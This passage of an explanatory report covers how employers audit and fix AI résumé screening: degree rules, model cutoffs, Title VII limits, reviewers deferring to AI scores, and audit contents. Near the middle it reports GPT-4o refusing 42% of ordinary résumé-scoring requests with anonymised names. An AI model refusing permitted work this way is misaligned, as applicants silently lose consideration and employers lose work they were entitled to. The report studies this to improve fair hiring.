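The last column contains estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. The researchers inferred how these people would have done from the results of interviewees with similar records, which works only if recruiters were not acting on information missing from the data. To check this, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were far stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that was not recorded in the data, the strict ones should have picked better candidates, but they did not. Among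 applicants who were interviewed, both models' scores predicted who would be hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences did not.

This is good evidence that the recruiters were choosing badly by the company's own standards, and that supervised learning can improve on them while shutting out Black and Hispanic applicants. It is weaker evidence that the exploration model finds better workers. "Quality" here means that the company's interviewers wanted the applicant and the applicant accepted, so the measure includes any bias in the interviews. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among them, people the recruiters would have favored were less likely to get the top rating, and the models' scores correlated positively with getting it, but mostly not significantly.

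The study also provides no direct evidence about people without degrees, since every job required a bachelor's degree. The bonus rewards any rare characteristic, so it should favor unusual backgrounds in general, but it cannot help applicants whom a knockout rule has already rejected. The main version used race and sex as inputs, which is legally risky. Removing them reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and slightly reduced the estimated hiring rate.

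### What a degree tells an employer

Employers have reasonable grounds for screening by degree. Some courses teach what the job requires. Even when they don't, finishing a degree takes years of persistence and some academic ability, and the economist Michael Spence argued in the 1970s that a credential can be informative simply because it is harder for less able people to get. A degree is also easy to check, which matters when a thousand people apply for one job, and it is harder to fake than a list of skills.

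Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer and Aurel Hizmo compared American workers' wages with their scores on an ability test that employers had not seen. College graduates' pay reflected their ability almost from the start of their careers, while high-school graduates' pay came to reflect it only gradually. Something about college, perhaps the name of the school or the grades, lets employers see ability early. Employers know less about people without degrees, which is a reason to look harder at them.

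Years of education only weakly predict job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of research on hiring methods put the correlation at 0.10. If education and performance both follow bell curves, someone in the more educated half of a group has a 53% chance of being in the better-performing half. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues, who argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction, put the correlation with performance at 0.33 for work-sample tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions. By the same calculation, someone in the higher-scoring half has a 61% chance of being in the better-performing half for work-sample tests and a 64% chance for structured interviews.

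The 0.10 correlation is an average across many jobs and is based on years of schooling instead of relevant degrees, so it is a poor guide to hiring nurses or structural engineers. People in the same job also tend to have similar educations, which probably makes the correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants. Thomas Ng and Daniel Feldman's 2009 review of 293 studies found that more educated workers did somewhat better at their core tasks, were more creative and were absent less often. Education does predict performance, but too weakly to justify rejecting everyone without a degree instead of giving degrees some weight in a score.

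Direct comparisons between workers with and without degrees in the same job are suggestive at best. In a 2017 Harvard Business School survey, many employers said that experienced workers without degrees performed as well as graduates, or nearly as well, on measures such as productivity and time to promotion. *Skills-Based Hiring*, a report on employers that had dropped degree requirements, found that at the companies that had changed their hiring the most, people hired without degrees stayed longer than their graduate colleagues. But both comparisons cover only people whom employers chose to hire, so they suffer from selective labels, and workers without degrees may stay longer because they have fewer offers elsewhere.

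Employers can also get information about applicants from AI interviews. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran an experiment with 1,108 applicants who had completed a 30- to 40-minute interview with an AI system. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score, while others also saw a report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. They passed 29% of the candidates chosen without the report and 46% of those chosen with it.

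The margin of error is wide, and a similar experiment in a live hiring process found a 20-point gap that was not quite statistically significant. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that sells the interviews, and the study has no data on how people performed once hired. Its most useful result for non-traditional applicants comes from 4,372 past candidates. A model using résumé and job information predicted who would pass the final interview with an AUC of 0.62 for junior roles and 0.78 for more senior ones. Adding the micro1 interview raised these AUCs to 0.79 and 0.86. Résumés were least informative about people with short track records, a group that would include most career changers.

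The interview also shifts the work of screening to applicants. About 75% of the people Aka and colleagues invited never finished it. Those who finished were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they had failed, so the interview probably also measures how hard someone is looking for work. An employer would need to count these dropouts by group, as with abandoned application forms.

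## Acting on the findings and testing again

Suppose an audit of screening for the data analyst job finds that the degree question rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, and the employer has no evidence that graduates do the job better. The employer can drop or rewrite the question, replace it with a skill test, move the model's cutoff, retrain the model, have people review the rejected applications, or stop using the tool.

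Employers can try several of these on old applications before changing anything for real applicants. Take the pool of 400 white and 200 Black applicants in which the degree question rejected 100 white and 80 Black applicants, and the model then recommended 120 white and 42 Black applicants. Reruns might give results like these:

| Version of the screen | Recommended | White rate | Black rate | Impact ratio | Recommended without a degree |
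|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree required (current) | 162 | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | 0 of 180 |
| Degree or four years of relevant experience | 191 | 34% | 27.5% | 0.81 | 29 of 180 |
| No degree question | 204 | 36% | 30% | 0.83 | 42 of 180 |
| No degree question, higher cutoff | 162 | 28.8% | 23.5% | 0.82 | 30 of 180 |

The version with the higher cutoff would matter most in a lawsuit. It produces a shortlist of the same length with a smaller disparity, so the employer could hardly object that the alternative costs more. The employer should not use the ratios to choose among the three alternatives, because recommending one more Black applicant would raise a ratio by about 0.014, which makes 0.81 and 0.83 practically the same. It should also check its choice on a different hiring round.

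With the question dropped, the model still recommends 23% of applicants without degrees and 39% of graduates. Only evidence about performance can show whether that gap is justified. The rerun also leaves out people who never applied because the advertisement asked for a degree.

### Dropping or rewriting the degree rule

Editing a screening rule takes minutes, though someone has to check that the job doesn't need the requirement. In *A Report on Expanding State Job Opportunities for Individuals Without a Bachelor's Degree*, the Texas State Auditor's Office (2026) reviewed the state's 336 job series and found 31 for which laws or regulations require a degree. The larger burden is reading more applications. In *DHR Report Highlights Success of Replacing Bachelor's Degree Requirement With Relevant Experience*, the Delaware Department of Human Resources (2024) reports that applications for family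 service specialist jobs rose by 575% after the state accepted relevant experience in place of a bachelor's degree. For human resources jobs, they rose by only 9%.

Delaware also reported fewer unqualified applicants and lower vacancy rates. Some of the drop in unqualified applicants probably comes from the new definition, since experienced people without degrees used to count as unqualified. The state was also raising salaries, paying bonuses and advertising heavily at the time, so the drop in vacancies can't be credited to the rule change alone. The announcement gave no figure for how many people without degrees the state hired.

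*Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), the largest study of hiring itself, used workers' online career histories to follow about 11,300 roles at large firms (a role being one occupation at one employer). The average gain of 3.5 percentage points combined results from three kinds of employer. About 37% of firms, including Walmart, Apple and Cigna, hired roughly 18% more people without degrees into these roles. Another 45%, including Bank of America and Oracle, changed their advertisements but not their hiring. The other 18%, including Delta and Uber, hired more people without degrees at first and then went back to their old pattern.

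Between 52% and 57% of hires in these roles had a bachelor's degree, both before and after the change. More than four in ten were therefore hired without a degree while the advertisement still asked for one, which suggests that many of these requirements were preferences that recruiters could waive. Sigelman and colleagues found that firms that changed in name only already had a somewhat larger share of hires without degrees before the change, and suggested that these firms may already have found most of the suitable candidates without degrees. Removing a knockout rule that software enforces on everyone could have a larger effect than removing a line from an advertisement, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

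A later study, *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), analyzed more than 1,000 major US employers and found an even smaller change. Those that removed degree requirements increased the share of hires with non-degree credentials, such as industry certificates, by 2 percentage points. This is a different measure, because some people with certificates also have degrees.

Results from state governments are harder to interpret. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the share of state job postings requiring a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year after a state committed to reducing degree requirements. Three of the four authors work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for such commitments, and the study measured postings rather than hires. Colorado spent $700,000 and assigned three staff members to the change.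 According to The Hechinger Report's *No college degree, no problem?*, 25% of its 2024 hires in the affected job classes had no degree, about the same as in 2023. But Colorado only started tracking this share in 2023, a year after the governor's order, so the share before the order is unknown.

Maryland seems to have done better. Its hires without college degrees rose by 41% while all hires rose by 14%, according to a figure from the consulting firm Deloitte published in Governing, a magazine for state and local officials. If both numbers are right, the share of hires without degrees grew by about a quarter (1.41/1.14 = 1.24). But Maryland officials told The Hechinger Report that they track the education of applicants and not of new hires, so the source of the 41% is unclear.

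A common failure is that employers reject applicants without degrees at a later stage instead. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 2,000 US employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation. It found that 23% had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years, but 76% still preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even for jobs that did not need one. In the analyst example, suppose recruiters interview 80 of the 162 graduates whom the model recommends but only eight of the 42 people without degrees. Then 19% of all graduates who applied get an interview, against 4% of the others, so most of the rule's effect remains after the employer has removed it. Counting people without degrees at every stage, before and after the change, would reveal this within one hiring round.

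### Replacing the degree with a test of the skill

Employers often adopt a degree rule to shorten the pile of applications, so if they remove it, they need another way to choose. For an analyst job, they could use a work sample, such as cleaning and summarizing a small data set. Work samples predict job performance much better than years of education do, and the sergeant could take one on the same terms as a statistics graduate.

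The employer has to write the exercise, score it and replace it when the answers leak. Many applicants will not spend the time to do it. If they dropped out at the same rate as the people whom Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview, only about 150 of the 600 would finish. People with caregiving duties or two jobs may be more likely to drop out, so the audit has to count everyone invited. An exercise done at home also tests how well the applicant uses AI, since current models can easily clean a small data set. Supervising the exercise solves this but costs more.

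A test can exclude a protected group just as a diploma requirement can. The Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's aptitude tests along with its diploma rule, and the Black candidates in *Connecticut v. Teal* challenged a written test. The employer should pilot the exercise and calculate its selection rates before relying on it.

Accepting certificates is cheaper than testing but can recreate the bias against applicants without the right credentials. According to Rao and colleagues, the software company HubSpot requires a certification in inbound marketing, which is closely tied to its business. The relevance of most certificates is harder to judge. Sánchez notes that the nonprofit Credential Engine counted almost two million different credentials in the United States. A fixed list of a few hundred would therefore turn away most people who learned the skill elsewhere, including those who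 learned it at work and have no certificate.

### Moving the cutoff, for everyone

Lowering a model's cutoff is as quick as editing a rule, but it helps less than one might expect. If two groups' scores have the same spread but their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a cutoff that passes the top 10% of the higher-scoring group gives an impact ratio of 0.57. Passing 20% roughly doubles the number of interviews but raises the ratio only to 0.63. The ratio does not reach 0.8 until the tool passes about 59% of that group.

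An employer with few interview slots can still use a low cutoff if it draws interviewees at random from everyone who reaches it, instead of ranking them. The cutoff could be the lowest score that indicates someone can do the job. The Uniform Guidelines, as they stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), were consistent with this approach. They called for cutoffs consistent with acceptable proficiency in the workforce, and for extra evidence of validity from employers whose ranking had more adverse impact than a pass/fail screen would. However, if a score of 90 predicts better work than a score of 75, a lottery ignores that information.

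Setting a lower cutoff for one race would close the gap at once, but the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have said little about whether a résumé score counts as such a test, but an employer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

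Congress added the ban in 1991 because state employment offices had been testing job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery and reporting each person's percentile within their own racial group. Two people of different races could give the same answers and get different scores. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a National Academies book, discusses how the Labor Department, which ran the testing program, and the Justice Department disagreed about whether it was legal. The ban settled the dispute, and the Labor Department gave up the practice.

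Dropping a degree requirement may change the racial makeup of a shortlist as much as separate cutoffs by race would, but the law treats it differently because the new rule is the same for every applicant. A white applicant without a degree benefits as much as a Black one. Title VII also gives employers a reason to make such changes, since refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact can make a practice unlawful.

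The legally safer course is to leave a finished hiring round alone, change the screening rule before the next one, and write down the job-related reasons for the change. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion test after seeing that hardly any Black firefighters would be promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination against those who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to people of every race while they are designing it.

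The ban does not cover education, so it does not stop an employer from using a lower cutoff for applicants without degrees, for example because the model underrates them. The employer would still need to test that policy for adverse impact, and adopting it to reach a racial target would risk a claim of intentional discrimination.

### Retraining the model or changing what it reads

If the barrier is in the scoring, a vendor can retrain the model, which may take weeks and requires validating it again. Retraining does not always remove the barrier. Pymetrics built its models to limit disparate impact, but some positions still had adverse impact. Retraining also fails when another feature substitutes for the one the vendor removed. An employer that has always required degrees would first have to interview some applicants without them to collect training data, as in the exploration method of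 Li and colleagues.

Employers that score résumés with a general-purpose language model usually can't retrain it, so many add an instruction to be fair. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, June 2026) found that this did almost nothing. The researchers converted 60 real, anonymized American résumés in finance and healthcare into *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, and put 12 men's and 12 women's names on each. Five language models scored them from 1 to 10 in Japanese. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, reduced the gap by 0.02 points, a change indistinguishable from zero, and the gap grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

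Other prompt changes have done no better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking models to explain their reasoning nor adding a statement encouraging diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced bias compared with the original prompt. In the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may even amplify bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple anti-bias instructions worked in simplified tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Earlier studies had suggested that such instructions could eliminate the bias. An employer that tests its instruction on a bare prompt may get a reassuring result that does not hold in use.

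When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder, the gap between men and women fell from 0.14 points to almost nothing. The gap had to vanish because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The experiment therefore confirms that the models reacted to names, but it doesn't measure how much bias remains in real résumés, where languages, hobbies and wording can still reveal who wrote them.

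The study's more useful finding was that, as a side effect, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. That model is now old, and the other four didn't have this problem, but an employer whose software treated a refusal as a missing score could have dropped two-fifths of its applicants without noticing. After any change of this kind, the employer should count how many applications come back without a score.

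Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by finding patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralizing them while the model ran. The remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models performed their tasks nearly as well as before. This method requires access to the model's parameters, so a vendor using an open-weight model could apply it, but an employer that buys access to a closed model could not.

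None of these experiments tried to stop a model from penalizing a missing degree. For jobs that don't need a degree, the closest equivalent to removing names is to delete the education section and any mention of degrees in the scoring instructions. This is simpler than hiding someone's sex because the information is mostly in one place, though a job title like "graduate trainee" would still reveal a degree. Rescoring a few hundred applications with and without the section would show whether deleting it helped.

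### Sending rejected applications to people

In the analyst example, the form and the model together reject 438 of the 600 applicants. A recruiter spending three minutes on each application could read the rejected ones in about 22 hours, which is practical for one job but not for a thousand. The larger problem is that reviewers tend to agree with the software.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a résumé written for another job. The researchers invented the AI recommendations so they could control the bias in them, and measured how often participants chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

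For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants favored white candidates 49% of the time when they saw no recommendations. When the AI recommended only white candidates, this rose to 90%. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, participants favored them 91% of the time. For low-status jobs such as housekeeper, participants followed severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time. They also closely matched milder bias, favoring white candidates for high-status jobs 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time.

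Skepticism about the AI's recommendations did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them hardly changed their choices when the bias matched common stereotypes, but their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening chose stereotype-defying candidates up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

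The 90% figure describes an extreme case, and the setting probably made deference more likely than it is among recruiters. The candidates were almost equally good, so following the AI did not lead to worse choices. The participants were also sometimes careless, choosing the candidate with the wrong résumé in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. But recruiters often reject applications from many similar candidates with little time to read them, so the basic finding probably applies to them too. The researchers concluded in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

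Advice from software can also pull reviewers the other way. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes research at Macquarie University in Australia in which human resources professionals chose between candidates with and without disabilities. In one experiment, 238 professionals picked the disabled candidate only 34% of the time when the decision was complex, compared with a neutral rate of 50%. Generative AI that prompted professionals to focus on job-relevant skills and fairness raised the rate compared with a standard AI tool, nearly doubling it in some cases. In some scenarios it overcorrected, and they chose disabled candidates more than half the time.

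The participants were professionals, which makes the result more relevant than one from online volunteers. But together, the two experiments suggest that reviewers follow whatever the software recommends, so inclusive advice needs the same testing as a biased score. Neither experiment included candidates without a degree or with a career gap.

To prevent reviewers from following the model's score, the employer can give them a mixture of rejected and recommended applications without the scores or reasons for rejection, and ask which applicants they would interview. A second group can review the same applications with the scores. If the blind reviewers would interview 15% of the rejected applicants and the second group only 3%, most of the difference is deference to the software. Blind review of a random sample each month takes far less work than reading every application, but it helps only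 the applicants in the sample.

### Giving up the tool

An employer should stop using a tool that doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, such as one that scores a résumé almost as highly for the wrong job as for the right one. The reading time it saves doesn't justify keeping it, because choosing applicants at random would save as much. Stopping also makes sense if a disparity remains after the other remedies and the employer can't show that the score predicts job performance.

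An employer that stops using scoring software puts all the screening back on people, whose biases field experiments had documented long before anyone used language models. Participants in the Wilson experiment showed no significant racial preference without AI, but they knew researchers were watching. The employer therefore needs to keep recording selection rates. It should also check the application form, since a knockout question will keep rejecting people after the employer cancels the software.

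### What the audit report should contain

Much of the published evidence about screening tools is hard to use because the reports leave out which tool, job or applicants they cover. The table shows what the audit of the analyst job might record. It adds 60 applicants who did not state their race, 15 of whom the tool recommended.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Model 4.2, with its full prompt; form settings as of 3 March |
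| Job and dates | Data analyst, Ohio office; applications from January to June; same cutoff throughout |
| Stages | Numbers starting the form, finishing it, passing the degree question, recommended, interviewed and hired |
| Counts, including unknowns | White 120 of 400; Black 42 of 200; race unknown 15 of 60 |
| Impact ratio and bounds | 0.70 from recorded answers; between 0.53 and 0.98 allowing for the unknowns |
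| Credentials | Among applicants with recorded race, 162 of 420 graduates and none of 180 others recommended; separate rows for gaps, foreign degrees and earlier occupations |
| Validity evidence | None for the degree requirement; work-sample pilot under way |
| Alternatives tried | The four versions of the screen, the one chosen and why |
| Auditor's independence | Who paid, what else the auditor sells to the employer or vendor, and who could change the text |

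The lower bound of 0.53 is (42/245)/(135/415), calculated by treating all 45 rejected applicants of unknown race as Black and all 15 recommended ones as white.

The report should describe the auditor's independence in enough detail for readers to check it, rather than just call the auditor "independent". In the pymetrics audit, for example, the company could not veto the findings. The report should also give the auditor's conclusion for each job separately and state which results would have counted as a failure.

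### When to test again

New York City requires a new audit every year, but a tool can change many times in between. The employer should test again whenever any of these change:

- the model, its prompt or the parser
- a knockout rule, a cutoff or the wording of a question
- the jobs or regions the tool covers
- the mix of applicants, for example after a new advertising campaign or a wave of layoffs nearby

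A complaint that names a particular rule should also start a test of that rule, even if the yearly audit is recent.

Vendors do not always announce updates, so the employer needs a way to notice them. It can run the same 200 old applications through the tool every month and compare the decisions with the original ones. Suppose two runs on the same day give the same pass or fail decision for 97% of the applications. If agreement with the original results later falls to 88%, the tool has probably changed, and the employer should ask the vendor what happened.

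Confirming that a remedy worked takes longer. If dropping the degree question raises the share of Black applicants whom the tool recommends from 21% to 30%, the employer needs about 360 Black applicants before the change and another 360 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 200 Black applicants per hiring round, that means nearly two rounds before the change and nearly two after. Until then, the rerun of old applications is better evidence about the tool, and the employer should keep the old applications and settings to repeat the comparison.
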